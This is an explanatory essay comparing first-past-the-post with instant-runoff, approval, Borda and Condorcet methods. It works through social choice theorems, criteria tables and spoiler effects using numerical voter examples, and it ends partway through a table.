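# Is first-past-the-post a worse voting method than its alternatives? The evidence from social choice theory and comparative elections

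## What first-past-the-post is and what it is compared with

First-past-the-post is a voting method in which each voter marks one candidate and the candidate with the most marks wins. Political scientists usually call it plurality voting. A plurality is the largest share of the votes, and a majority is more than half of them. With two candidates and no tie, the winner has both. With three or more, a candidate can win even if most voters marked someone else. The popular name comes from horse racing and is slightly misleading, because there is no post, or fixed number of votes, that a candidate must reach to win. In a crowded race, a quarter of the votes may be enough.

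The Bahamas' Parliamentary Elections Act, as quoted in International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature*, states the rule in one line. The winner is "the candidate receiving the greatest number of regular votes". A later clause instead refers to "a majority of regular votes", which is a common but loose use of "majority".

### Where countries use it

Counts of the countries that use first-past-the-post differ. The *Electoral System Design Database* of International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, lists 61 of 217 countries and territories as using it in national legislative elections, compared with 84 that use party-list systems. About a dozen of the 61 combine it with another method, including Singapore and Panama. The United Kingdom, Canada, India, Bangladesh, Nigeria, Kenya and Malaysia use it alone, as does the United States except in a few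 states. First-past-the-post is rare in Europe (3 of 48 countries and territories) and common in the Americas (17 of 42).

The Electoral Reform Society's *How many countries around the world use proportional representation?* (2023) gives a lower figure, fewer than 55 countries. The society, a British group, campaigns for proportional representation, but the gap probably reflects differences in record-keeping more than advocacy. International IDEA includes small territories such as Tokelau and the Cayman Islands, and some of its entries are old. It lists Sierra Leone under first-past-the-post in an entry dated 2018, while the society's list, updated in November 2025, puts the country under party lists. Any count of countries also understates how many people live under the method, since India alone has nearly 1.5 billion.

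Many of the countries that use first-past-the-post are former British colonies, and several other former colonies have given it up. Australia changed to ranked ballots for its House of Representatives in 1918, South Africa to party lists in 1994, New Zealand to a mixed system in 1996 and Papua New Guinea to ranked ballots in 2002. The United Kingdom may follow. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Labour's next manifesto would promise a change of electoral system (Warner 2026, *Andy Burnham says Labour will run on a manifesto*) and announced a national commission on the subject (Barber 2026, *Campaigners hail ‘historic moment’ as Andy Burnham announces national commission*). In Alaska, which uses ranked ballots, voters in November 2026 rejected a measure to bring back general elections with a single mark, by an unofficial 53.52 per cent to 46.48 (Percival 2026, *Alaska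 voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). It was the second such vote in two years.

### Other ways of filling one seat

The two-round system starts with the same ballot as first-past-the-post. A candidate who wins a majority is elected. If nobody does, the leading candidates, usually two, go to a second vote held later. France elects its National Assembly this way, and most countries that elect a president directly use some version of it, according to *Proportional representation primer* (Kaminski, 2026).

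Instant-runoff voting serves the same purpose as a separate runoff election, but voters go to the polls only once. They rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first places, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated, and each of those ballots moves to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. This repeats until one candidate has a majority of the ballots still being counted. A ballot that ranks none of the remaining candidates is called exhausted and leaves the count. Americans mostly call the method ranked-choice voting, the British call it the alternative vote, and Australians call it preferential voting.

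Under approval voting, voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins. The only difference from first-past-the-post is that voters may mark more than one candidate, so the ballot papers can look identical.

Under the Borda count, voters rank the candidates, each place in the ranking earns points that fall in equal steps, and the candidate with the highest total wins. With three candidates, a first place can earn 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Some writers prefer 3, 2 and 1, which gives the same result as long as every voter ranks every candidate, because it adds the same amount to each total. International IDEA lists only one national parliament elected by this method, Nauru's, which uses a modified version.

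A Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, is a candidate who beats every other candidate in one-to-one majority comparisons. In each comparison, the winner is the candidate whom more voters rank above the other, regardless of where they rank the remaining candidates. A Condorcet loser is a candidate who loses every one of these comparisons. A Condorcet method is any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

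### One hundred voters, six counts

A small example shows how far the methods can diverge. Suppose that 100 voters have these preferences among three candidates:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 27 | C | B | A |

These are sincere preferences, meaning the voters' true rankings of the candidates. For now, we assume that everyone votes according to them.

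| Method | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| First-past-the-post | A 40, B 33, C 27 | A |
| Two-round system | Second vote between A and B: B 60, A 40 | B |
| Instant-runoff voting | C drops out, 27 ballots move to B: B 60, A 40 | B |
| Borda count (2, 1, 0) | B 133, C 87, A 80 | B |
| Condorcet methods | B beats A 60 to 40 and C 73 to 27 | B |
| Approval voting | Depends on how many candidates each voter approves | A, B or C |

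Candidate A wins under first-past-the-post with 40 marks. The other 60 voters all put A last, so A would lose to either B or C by 60 to 40 in a head-to-head contest. This makes A the Condorcet loser, the candidate who loses to each of the others head-to-head. B is the Condorcet winner, who beats each of the others. First-past-the-post ballots don't reveal this because each has a single mark, so a ballot for B doesn't show whether the voter's second choice is A or C.

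The Borda count uses all the rankings in the table. B gets two points from each of the 33 voters who rank it first and one from each of the other 67, who rank it second, for a total of 133. C gets 54 points from first places and 33 from second places, for a total of 87. A, the first-past-the-post winner, finishes last with 80 points, all from its 40 first places.

The rankings alone don't determine the winner under approval voting, because they don't show which candidates each voter finds acceptable. If all 100 voters approve only their favourite, the totals are the same as under first-past-the-post and A wins. If they all approve their top two, B wins with 100 approvals to C's 60 and A's 40. If the 33 supporters of B also approve C, and everyone else approves only their favourite, C wins with 60 approvals to A's 40 and B's 33. A can lose even if few voters approve a second candidate. If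 8 of C's 27 supporters also approve B, and nobody else approves a second candidate, B beats A by 41 to 40.

The alternatives agree in the table, but they can also elect different candidates. If the two smaller groups swap sizes, so that 27 voters rank B first and 33 rank C first, A still wins under first-past-the-post and B still beats each opponent one to one. Under instant-runoff voting, B now has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and C wins the final count by 60 to 40. The two-round system also elects C.

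A Condorcet winner does not always exist. *Condorcet Voting* (Foley and Maskin, 2025) gives an example with candidates x, y and z: 35 per cent of voters rank them x, y, z; 34 per cent rank them y, z, x; and 31 per cent rank them z, x, y. Then 66 per cent prefer x to y, 69 per cent prefer y to z, and 65 per cent prefer z to x. Each candidate loses to one of the others, and every Condorcet method needs a fallback rule for such cases. One fallback, the minimax rule, elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest, which here is x.

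Circles seem to be rare in practice. Foley and Maskin cite a study of 185 American ranked-choice elections between 2002 and 2022 in which nobody had a majority of first places. All but two had a Condorcet winner. They caution that none of those elections used a Condorcet method, and a different rule might have drawn different candidates or rankings. There is also a theoretical reason to expect few circles. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that a Condorcet winner must exist if the candidates stand along a line, such as left to right, and every voter likes candidates less the further they are from that voter's favourite on either side. The winner is then the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle of the electorate. The 100 voters above fit this pattern with the candidates in the order A, B, C. Forty have their favourite at A's end and 27 at C's, so the middle of the electorate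 falls among B's supporters.

### Ways of filling a legislature

Everything so far concerns a race with one winner. Proportional representation, which requires more than one seat, covers any system designed to give parties seats in proportion to their votes. Kaminski counts about 118 countries with proportional or nearly proportional legislative elections, and about 60 that use first-past-the-post or another winner-take-all method.

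List systems are the most common form of proportional representation. Each party puts up a list of candidates, either in a district with several seats or nationwide, and wins seats roughly in proportion to its share of the vote. Under closed lists, as in Spain and South Africa, the party decides which of its candidates take those seats. Open lists, as in Brazil and Finland, give voters a say in that choice. Many countries also set a threshold, most often 5 per cent of the vote, below which a party wins no seats.

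A mixed-member proportional system keeps local representatives. Voters elect district members, usually by first-past-the-post, and list seats then bring each party's total into line with its vote share. Germany and New Zealand have such systems. Wales had one until 2026, when it elected its parliament under a new list system that is already under review, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Six months on* (2026). Mixed-member proportional systems are proportional because the list seats compensate for the district results. In a chamber with 50 district seats and 50 list seats, a party that won 10 per cent of the vote but no districts would get 10 seats with full compensation. In Japan and some two dozen other countries, the list seats are allocated without regard to the district results, so the same party would get about 5.

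The single transferable vote uses ranked ballots in districts with several seats, as in Ireland and Malta. A candidate needs a quota of votes to win a seat. The usual quota is the number of ballots divided by one more than the number of seats, rounded down, plus one, so 100 voters filling three seats have a quota of 26. Votes above the quota pass to the voters' next choices. If no remaining candidate has a quota, the one with the fewest votes drops out and those votes pass on too. In Kaminski's worked example, five candidates, A to E, start with 30, 25, 18, 15 and 12 first preferences. A wins a seat, and A's 4 surplus votes raise B from 25 to 29, which wins B the second seat. B's surplus of 3 goes to C, who reaches only 21. No remaining candidate has a quota, so E drops out, and E's 12 votes take D from 15 to 27. D wins the last seat even though C began with more first preferences.

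### Why there are two questions

When an election fills a single seat, such as a presidency or a district's seat in parliament, the voting method must determine which candidate has the best claim to it. For this purpose, first-past-the-post is compared with the two-round system, instant-runoff voting, approval voting, the Borda count and Condorcet methods. Electing a legislature also raises the question of how to divide many seats among the parties. Countries with first-past-the-post settle this indirectly, by adding up the results of separate district races.

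Suppose that A, B and C are parties and that a chamber has 100 districts, each with the same 40, 33 and 27 voters as in the example. First-past-the-post gives party A all 100 seats, and instant-runoff voting gives them all to party B. A proportional system would give A, B and C 40, 33 and 27 seats. Real districts differ, so real sweeps are seldom this complete, but the example separates two faults that critics often treat as one. The first is that A wins against the wishes of 60 voters in every 100, which happens because the method counts only one mark per voter and can be fixed by a better count. The second is that two parties with large followings win no seats. This results from electing a single member per district, so ranked ballots do not fix it.

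A country can use single-member districts without using first-past-the-post. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 41 of the world's 106 democracies elect all or a substantial share of their lawmakers from single-member districts. These include Australia and France, neither of which uses first-past-the-post to elect its lower house. Gerrymandering, the drawing of boundaries to favour one party, is also a problem of small districts, whatever the counting method. Larger districts are not enough on their own, because if voters have as many votes as there are seats, the largest group can often win every seat, as happened in Polish Senate elections between 1991 and 2007.

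The evidence on single-seat elections also differs from the evidence on legislatures. For a single seat, researchers can take one set of rankings, count it by every rule and see who would have won, though under another rule people might have voted differently or other candidates might have stood. For legislatures they mostly have to compare countries, or one country before and after a reform, and countries did not pick their systems at random. The political scientist Stein Rokkan argued that established parties in continental Europe adopted proportional representation in the early twentieth century to protect themselves, because the growing socialist vote threatened to wipe them out under winner-take-all rules. In Britain, Canada and the United States, the suffrage widened before strong labour parties existed, and the parties in power had little reason to change the system. So a difference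 between the two groups of countries today may come from the voting system or from whatever led them to choose it. Kaminski regards this as a weakness in much of the field's evidence, and conclusions about legislatures seem to deserve less confidence as a result.

### What "worse" could mean

People judge voting methods by several standards. Some are logical criteria, which a method meets only if it satisfies them for every possible set of ballots. One such criterion is that a method should never elect a Condorcet loser. The example of 100 voters above proves that first-past-the-post fails this criterion, but does not show how often it elects such a candidate. Another standard is the quality of the winners, which depends partly on how often a method elects good candidates and partly on what makes a candidate good. Most readers will probably think B is the better choice in the example. A defender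 of first-past-the-post can answer that more voters want A than any other candidate, that B is the second choice of 67 voters, and that rankings do not show whether those voters like B or only dislike B less than someone else.

Room for strategy matters because voters may not vote sincerely. Under first-past-the-post, the 27 supporters of C could vote for B instead and get their second choice rather than their last. B, the Condorcet winner, would then win, but only because these voters had correctly guessed how others would vote and abandoned their favourite.

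The remaining standards apply mainly to legislatures. Proportionality is how closely parties' shares of seats match their shares of votes, and political scientists' standard measure of it is the Gallagher index. Accountability is whether voters can tell who was responsible for a government's record and remove them. Effects on policy, turnout, and the election of women and minorities are the most important standard if they are real, but also the hardest to establish.

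These standards can conflict. Foley and Maskin credit the Borda count with taking some account of how strongly voters feel, since a higher place earns more points, but they rank it below Condorcet methods because voters can gain by ranking their favourite's closest rival lower. For legislatures, the sharpest conflict is between proportionality and accountability. According to Kaminski, the chief advantage of winner-take-all systems is that they tend to produce single-party governments, which are clearly responsible for what they do. No party can govern alone in the chamber of 40, 33 and 27 seats, so two will probably have to agree on a programme after the election, when voters can no longer accept or reject it. In the chamber where party A holds every seat, 60 voters in 100 have the government they ranked last, but they all know which party to vote against at the next election.

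## The criteria that first-past-the-post meets and fails

With two candidates, first-past-the-post, instant-runoff voting, the Borda count and every Condorcet method elect whichever candidate more voters prefer. Approval voting does too if voters mark only the one they prefer. With three or more candidates, these methods can elect different winners. Two theorems from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, help explain why.

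### May's theorem and the case of two candidates

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, set four conditions for a method of choosing between two options. The method must give a definite result, which may be a tie, for every possible set of votes. It must treat voters alike, so that if two people swap votes the result stays the same (anonymity). It must treat the options alike, so that if everyone reverses their preference the result reverses too (neutrality). If an option is winning or tied and a voter moves towards it, that option must win outright (positive responsiveness). May proved that simple majority rule is the only method that meets all four conditions.

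The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of voters on each side can matter. If the sides are equal, reversing every preference leaves the numbers unchanged, so a neutral method must produce a tie. One more vote for either option must then break the tie in its favour, and further votes for that option cannot change the result.

Each condition rules out different voting rules. Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, a set of lecture slides on May's paper, gives examples that break just one condition each. Counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity. Requiring two-thirds of the votes for one option breaks neutrality, because it protects the other. Requiring unanimity, with a tie otherwise, breaks positive responsiveness, because one changed vote will usually not break the tie. Some of these rules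 are useful, since a country may want to protect its constitution with a two-thirds requirement. But an election between two people for the same office offers no obvious reason to favour either, so majority rule is the natural benchmark.

Majority rule extends to three candidates in more than one way. First-past-the-post elects the candidate with the most votes, while Condorcet methods compare each pair of candidates by majority vote. In a 1963 passage that Hansen quotes, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that first-past-the-post and the Borda count both satisfy May's conditions with more than two options. May's theorem therefore gives first-past-the-post no advantage over the Borda count in a three-way race.

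### Arrow's theorem

Arrow had already published a more discouraging result in 1951. His theorem concerned methods that rank all the options, but Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, state a version for methods that choose a winner. If there are at least three candidates and voters may rank them in any order, no method can meet all of these conditions:

- Pareto: if every voter prefers x to y, then y does not win.
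- Anonymity: all voters count equally.
- Neutrality: the method treats all candidates equally.
- Decisiveness: there is a single winner, apart from rare ties.
- Ordinality: only the voters' rankings matter, and not how strongly they feel.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if x wins, x would still win after some of the losing candidates left the race.

Arrow's own version replaced anonymity with the weaker condition that no single voter dictate the result, and it did not assume neutrality or decisiveness.

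First-past-the-post meets every condition on the list except independence of irrelevant alternatives. It meets the Pareto condition, for instance, because a candidate whom everyone ranks below some other candidate has no first places. It breaks independence in the earlier example of 100 voters, where 40 rank the candidates A, B, C, 33 rank them B, C, A and 27 rank them C, B, A. A wins with 40 first places, but if the last 27 voters moved B above C, B would win with 60, even though no voter had changed the order of A and B.

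A wins with 40 votes. If C withdraws, C's 27 supporters vote for B, and B beats A by 60 to 40. C loses in either case, and no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

Foley and Maskin explain why this matters, and their argument applies to these voters too. Suppose C stays on the ballot but every voter now ranks C last. Then 60 voters have B first and 40 have A first, so B should plainly win. But no voter has changed their preference between A and B. If B deserves to beat A now, it is hard to see why A deserved to win when some voters ranked C higher, given that C would lose to B by 73 to 27.

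Independence is still the most disputed condition on the list. Supporters of the Borda count can argue that the candidates a voter ranks between A and B are some evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other, and that a good method should use this information. If this argument is right, failing independence is a weaker objection to first-past-the-post, although first-past-the-post doesn't use this information either.

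Arrow's theorem does show, roughly, that all voting methods are flawed, but it doesn't follow, as people sometimes claim, that there is little to choose between them. Instant-runoff voting and the Borda count break independence of irrelevant alternatives too. Condorcet methods respect it whenever there is a Condorcet winner, but they need a fallback rule for circles, where they can also break it. In the earlier circle of 35, 34 and 31 per cent, the minimax rule elects x, but if y withdraws, z wins instead, beating x by 65 to 35.

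Approval voting avoids the theorem by violating ordinality, because voters' rankings do not determine which candidates they approve. Range voting, in which voters grade each candidate and the highest total wins, avoids it in the same way. Dasgupta and Maskin count both methods as satisfying independence. That is correct if voters keep the same marks when a candidate withdraws, but they may not. A voter who approved both A and B to keep C out has good reason to approve only one of them if C withdraws. Felsenthal's (2010) survey of 17 methods, *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, lists approval voting among those that fail independence.

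The second half of the claim does not follow. Arrow's theorem shows that each ranked method must break some condition for some set of rankings, but not how many sets of rankings cause a violation or how likely they are. First-past-the-post breaks independence with the 100 voters above, whose preferences fit along a line. A Condorcet method breaks it only when there is a circle, and Foley and Maskin's evidence suggests that circles are rare.

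### How widely each method satisfies the axioms

Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, asked for which kinds of preferences each voting method satisfies five conditions: Pareto, anonymity, neutrality, independence and decisiveness. By majority rule they mean electing the Condorcet winner.

First-past-the-post succeeds only if, among any three candidates, at least one is no voter's favorite of the three. The winner then has a majority of first places, and removing a loser from the race cannot reduce that majority. In effect, the method works when the contest is between two candidates. The same condition applies to runoff voting.

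First-past-the-post does better on this test than the Borda count, which needs more agreement among voters. For any three candidates, the Borda count needs all voters to agree that a particular one is the best, the worst, or in the middle. At least four of the six possible rankings must therefore be held by no voter, while first-past-the-post requires this of only two.

Majority rule does better than both. It works as long as the electorate does not contain the three rankings that together form a circle. Voters meet this requirement if they rank candidates by how close they are on a line from left to right. They also meet it if one of every three candidates is so divisive that nobody ranks that candidate second. Dasgupta and Maskin's example is the French presidential election of 2002, when polls suggested that nearly everyone placed Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or third among the three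 main candidates. Majority rule works for the 100 voters above because their rankings cannot form a circle, but first-past-the-post does not, because A, B and C are each somebody's favourite.

According to the main theorem, majority rule satisfies the five conditions for every range of preferences where any method does. And if another method ever produces a different result from majority rule within one of those ranges, there is some range where majority rule satisfies the conditions and the other method does not. In the 2020 paper, the same two economists added a condition that voters should have nothing to gain from strategic voting. No method can guarantee this for all preferences (the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, discussed in a later section). But they showed that only majority rule meets the full set of conditions wherever it can be met.

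This strongly supports electing Condorcet winners, with two reservations. Independence is the only one of the five conditions that first-past-the-post and the Borda count break, so the theorem will not persuade anyone who rejects independence. The theorem also compares ranges of possible preferences without accounting for how probable they are. Real electorates always include a few people with unusual rankings, so on a strict reading almost every election would fall outside every method's range. Dasgupta and Maskin show which method is most robust in principle, but election data are needed to measure how much difference this makes.

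### Criteria that look at one set of ballots

Felsenthal distinguishes undesirable results that are visible in a single set of preferences from those that appear only when we compare two elections that differ in one respect, such as an extra candidate or a few extra voters. First-past-the-post does badly on the first kind and rather well on much of the second.

The 100-voter example shows three failures. First-past-the-post elects A instead of B, the Condorcet winner. A is both the Condorcet loser and a majority loser, meaning that more than half the voters rank A last. The same result can occur when first-place votes split 34, 33 and 33, with 66 voters ranking the winner last.

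Instant-runoff voting, the two-round system and the Borda count cannot elect a Condorcet loser. Under the first two, the winner must beat another candidate in the final count, which a Condorcet loser cannot do. Under the Borda count, a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks them above a rival, so a candidate who loses every one-to-one comparison must finish below the average and so cannot win. In the example, the average is 100 points and A has 80.

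First-past-the-post does pass one test of this kind. If more than half the voters rank a candidate first, that candidate is sure to win, as long as they vote sincerely. The Borda count fails this test, even though it seems a minimal one. In one of Dasgupta and Maskin's examples, after a minor candidate leaves the race, 51 voters rank x first, y second and z third, and 49 rank y first, z second and x third. With 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, x gets 102 points and y gets 149, so the Borda count elects y although a majority of voters rank x first.

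### Criteria that compare two elections

A set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed the criterion of independence of clones in 1987. As Holliday and Pacuit (2021) explain in *Split Cycle*, it requires that adding or removing a clone make no difference to whether a candidate outside the set wins. First-past-the-post fails this criterion. In the 100-voter example, B and C are clones because every voter ranks A either above both or below both. A loses 60 to 40 against either one alone but wins when both run, because they split the 60 votes.

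Instant-runoff voting passes, because votes for an eliminated clone move to the next one. Under the Borda count, clones can help each other. In the example of 51 and 49 voters, y and z are clones. Without z, x would beat y by 51 to 49, so a party that wanted y to win could gain by nominating z as well.

Monotonicity requires that the winner still win if some voters move that candidate higher on their ballots and change nothing else. First-past-the-post passes, since moving a candidate up can only add to that candidate's total. Instant-runoff voting fails, because the extra support can change who drops out. In the earlier example, if C's 27 supporters have A as their second choice instead of B, C drops out and A wins by 67 to 33. If 7 of B's supporters then move A from last place to first, A has 47 first places, C has 27 and B has 26. B now drops out instead of C, B's remaining ballots go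 to C, and A loses to C by 47 to 53.

Participation requires that voters never get a worse result by voting sincerely than by staying at home. Under first-past-the-post, extra voters with the same favourite can only leave the winner unchanged or make their favourite win. Under instant-runoff voting, they can get a worse result by voting. In the earlier variation, 40 voters rank A, B, C, 27 rank B, C, A and 33 rank C, B, A. B drops out and C wins, which is the worst result for A's supporters. If 14 of them had stayed at home, A would have had 26 first places and dropped out instead, and B would have beaten C by 53 to 33. Holliday and Pacuit note that instant-runoff voting does give a weaker guarantee, which is that new voters cannot make a winning candidate lose by ranking that candidate first.

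The last criterion is reinforcement. If a candidate wins in each of two districts, the same candidate should win when officials count all the ballots together. First-past-the-post obviously passes, because the totals add up. Two districts of 100 voters show that instant-runoff voting can fail:

| Ranking | Voters in the east | Voters in the west |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 44 | 26 |
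| C, A, B | 26 | 44 |

In the east, C drops out and A beats B by 56 to 44. In the west, B drops out and A beats C by 56 to 44. When the two districts' votes are combined, B and C have 70 first-place votes each and A has 60, so A drops out despite having won both districts, and B beats C by 130 to 70.

Condorcet methods can fail reinforcement too. The minimax rule elects x in the circle of 35, 34 and 31 voters. In a second district, 51 voters rank x, z, y and 49 rank z, y, x. There x also wins, because more than half the voters rank it first. In the combined electorate, z beats x by 114 to 86 and y by 131 to 69, so every Condorcet method must elect z.

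### The methods compared

The table below uses ranked pairs, another of Tideman's proposals, as its Condorcet method. Ranked pairs accepts the one-to-one victories from largest to smallest, ignoring any that would complete a circle with those already accepted. In the circle of 35, 34 and 31, it accepts y over z and x over y, ignores z over x, and elects x. The entries for approval voting assume that voters mark one or more candidates from the top of their ranking.

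| Criterion | First-past-the-post | Instant-runoff voting | Approval voting | Borda count | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elects any candidate whom a majority rank first | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Elects the Condorcet winner | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Never elects the Condorcet loser | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Never elects a majority loser | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
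| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Fails | Fails | Passes only if marks stay the same | Fails | Fails |
| Independence of clones | Fails | Passes | Passes only if marks stay the same | Fails | Passes |
| Monotonicity | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Participation | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails with four or more candidates |
| Reinforcement | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

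Counting the criteria each method passes does not show which method is best, because the criteria overlap and some conflict. A majority loser, for example, is always a Condorcet loser as well. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, every Condorcet method fails participation for some electorate, so no method can meet every criterion.

There is a real case for first-past-the-post on these criteria. It passes four of the tests: majority favourite, monotonicity, participation and reinforcement. No other method in the table passes all four. Unlike instant-runoff voting, its most common rival in the English-speaking world, it ensures that a vote for a candidate never harms that candidate or elects someone the voter likes less than the candidate who would otherwise have won. Many people would expect this of any election. Officials can also count the ballots in each polling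 station and add up the results.

This case is weaker against approval voting, which also passes the last three tests because both methods just add up marks. Approval voting can defeat a majority's favourite, but only if some of that majority also mark the winner. The tests that first-past-the-post fails also seem more serious than the ones it passes. When A wins, 60 of the 100 voters would have preferred either of the other candidates, whereas a failure of monotonicity or participation shows up only in comparison with a hypothetical election. Such failures can still do harm, and one that happened often would matter more than a Condorcet failure that hardly ever happened, but the criteria don't show which is more common.

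### A conditional defence of the single mark

Goodin and List make the best argument from axioms for first-past-the-post in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006). They noticed that most critics assume voters have ranked all the candidates, whereas voters in many countries mark only one. For ballots with a single mark, they extended May's conditions to any number of candidates and proved that only plurality rule satisfies them.

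The proof resembles May's. Suppose some method gave the seat to B when A had 40 marks, B had 33 and C had 27. If A and B swapped totals, leaving A with 33 and B with 40, neutrality would require the method to elect A. But the same change can be made by moving 7 marks from A to B, and since B was already winning, positive responsiveness requires that B still win. The method would have to elect both A alone and B alone, which is impossible.

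This result is a good reply to one kind of criticism. Officials who see only 40, 33 and 27 marks cannot know that B is the Condorcet winner, because the same marks could come from an electorate in which most voters prefer A to both of the others. Any rule that gave the seat to someone other than A would rely on a guess, or favour some candidates or voters over others. Goodin and List add that a new way of counting affects perhaps a few hundred officials, while a new ballot affects millions of voters, so it may be reasonable for a country to treat its ballot as fixed.

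However, reformers want to change the ballot itself. Instant-runoff voting, approval voting, the Borda count and Condorcet methods all let voters mark more than one candidate, and the two-round system holds a second vote. Goodin and List's theorem does not compare first-past-the-post with any of these methods. It only rules out other ways of counting single marks, such as declaring a tie whenever nobody has a majority, and few people want those. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda objected that the plurality ballot does not let voters give a full enough account of their opinions. Goodin and List accept this objection, writing that "we do not defend single-vote balloting procedures" and agreeing that collecting full rankings would often be ideal.

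They also show that the type of ballot matters a great deal. If voters may mark as many candidates as they like, a similar theorem singles out approval voting, though it needs a slightly stronger form of anonymity than May's. May's version would also allow a method that counts each mark as half a vote when someone approves two candidates. The stronger version rules this out by requiring the same result if voters put a separate paper for each candidate into a separate box, so that nobody could tell which marks came from the same person.

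For ranked ballots, *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) keeps May's conditions and adds two main ones, along with some technical requirements. The first is that new voters who rank a winner first must not make that candidate lose. The second is that if a candidate would win without a particular rival in the race, and would beat that rival head-to-head, they must not both lose once the rival enters. With three candidates, any method that meets all of these conditions must choose a minimax winner. First-past-the-post fails the second added condition, because B would win without C and would beat C head-to-head, but loses to A once C enters.

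So the same general approach supports first-past-the-post when voters mark one candidate, approval voting when they approve candidates, and a Condorcet method when they rank them. It gives no reason to choose one ballot over another. Goodin and List mention two possible reasons to use a single mark. It requires very little of voters, and it may discourage them from scattering their votes. In California's 2003 election to replace its governor, there were 135 candidates, but five of them took 98 per cent of the vote and the winner had 49 per cent. Both reasons are sensible, but they depend on how voters behave and not on the theorem.

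### What voting theorists chose in 2010

In the summer of 2010, voting specialists at a workshop in Normandy voted on the best rule for electing the mayor of their town. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier 2011) reports the result. Twenty-two people voted on 18 rules, including first-past-the-post, and could approve as many as they liked.

Approval voting won with 15 approvals. Instant-runoff voting had 10, and Copeland's method, a Condorcet method that elects the candidate with the most one-to-one victories, had 9. The two-round system had 6 and the Borda count 4. Plurality had none, although the average voter approved between three and four rules. Two obscure Condorcet methods also had none.

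Several participants later explained their votes. Vincent Merlin considered plurality the worst rule on the list because it can elect a Condorcet loser. Laslier gave it 0 out of 100. Nicholas Miller, however, thought it worked perfectly well in most American partisan general elections, because they usually have only two serious candidates. He saw more need for approval voting in primaries and in non-partisan elections, such as those for many mayors.

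The vote is good evidence that these specialists did not favour first-past-the-post for this purpose, but not of much more. Only 22 people voted, all at a workshop on voting procedures, and some actively campaigned for a particular alternative. They improvised the list of rules on a paper board. They also interpreted the question differently, with some thinking of a large electorate and others of a city council choosing its own mayor.

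Because the vote used approval ballots, a rule with no approvals was not necessarily everyone's last choice. Felsenthal, for example, approved only Copeland's method and another Condorcet method, but he ranked plurality 14th of the 18 rules, two places above approval voting. William Zwicker, who had suggested the vote, approved many rules partly because this was the best way to make plurality look bad. Tideman thought approval voting was a reasonable way to learn how much general support each rule had but a poor way to decide which was best, because that would have required more time and a ranking of the options.

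All 18 rules choose one winner, since a town has only one mayor. The participants did not vote on whether first-past-the-post is a good way to elect a legislature.

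## Vote splitting and spoiler candidates

Much of the practical case against first-past-the-post concerns vote splitting, which occurs when two candidates appeal to the same voters, each voter can mark only one of them, and a third candidate wins with a minority of the vote. This is usually how first-past-the-post violates independence of irrelevant alternatives in real elections.

In the example of 100 voters, B would beat A by 60 to 40 if C withdrew. When C stands, 27 of those 60 voters mark C instead. They still prefer B to A, but their ballots no longer record that preference, so A wins with the same 40 votes because B now has only 33.

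The more candidates share a group of voters, the fewer votes their opponent needs to win. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, works out the case where they share the group equally. An opponent can then win with just over a third of the vote against two such candidates, just over a fifth against four, and just over a tenth against nine. Under instant-runoff voting, the opponent would need more than half in every case if the group's voters rank all of its candidates.

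### Spoilers, clones and candidates who only take votes

C is a spoiler, a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner. So is B, because C would beat A by 60 to 40 if B were not standing. Miller (2023), in *Ranked-choice voting and the spoiler effect*, calls such a pair mutual spoilers. The definition does not depend on who deserved to win, so B is a spoiler even though B beats both A and C head to head.

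B and C are also clones, since no voter ranks A between them, but a spoiler need not be a clone. If 5 of C's supporters ranked A second and B third, B and C would no longer be clones. C would still be a spoiler, because B would beat A by 55 to 45 without C. A method can therefore pass the test of independence of clones, as instant-runoff voting does, and still have spoilers. McCune and Wilson (2024) point out in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* that exact clones do not exist in real political elections, so they count spoilers directly.

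Some candidates take votes without changing who wins. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, attracts 5 of A's 40 supporters. A still wins, with 35 votes to B's 33, so D is not a spoiler. If D attracts 8 of them, A falls to 32 and B wins, so D is a spoiler. Many people would say that this spoiler improved the result, since B is the Condorcet winner.

Whether a minor candidate is a spoiler depends both on whether they got more votes than the winner's margin of victory and on where those votes would otherwise have gone. People often call a candidate a spoiler based on the margin alone.

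### Miller's eight types of election

Miller wrote his note as a supplement to a 2023 paper of the same main title by David McCune and Jennifer Wilson. He sorts three-candidate elections by the candidates' order on first preferences and by who would win each one-to-one contest. Leaving ties aside, this gives eight types. In the table below, the leader has the most first preferences and the third candidate has the fewest. The first row covers two types because the contest between the two losers makes no difference there.

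| One-to-one results | Spoilers under first-past-the-post | Spoilers under instant-runoff voting |
|---|---|---|
| Leader beats both others | None | None |
| Runner-up beats both others; leader beats third | Third | None |
| Runner-up beats both others; third beats leader | Runner-up and third | None |
| Third beats both others; leader beats runner-up | Runner-up | Runner-up |
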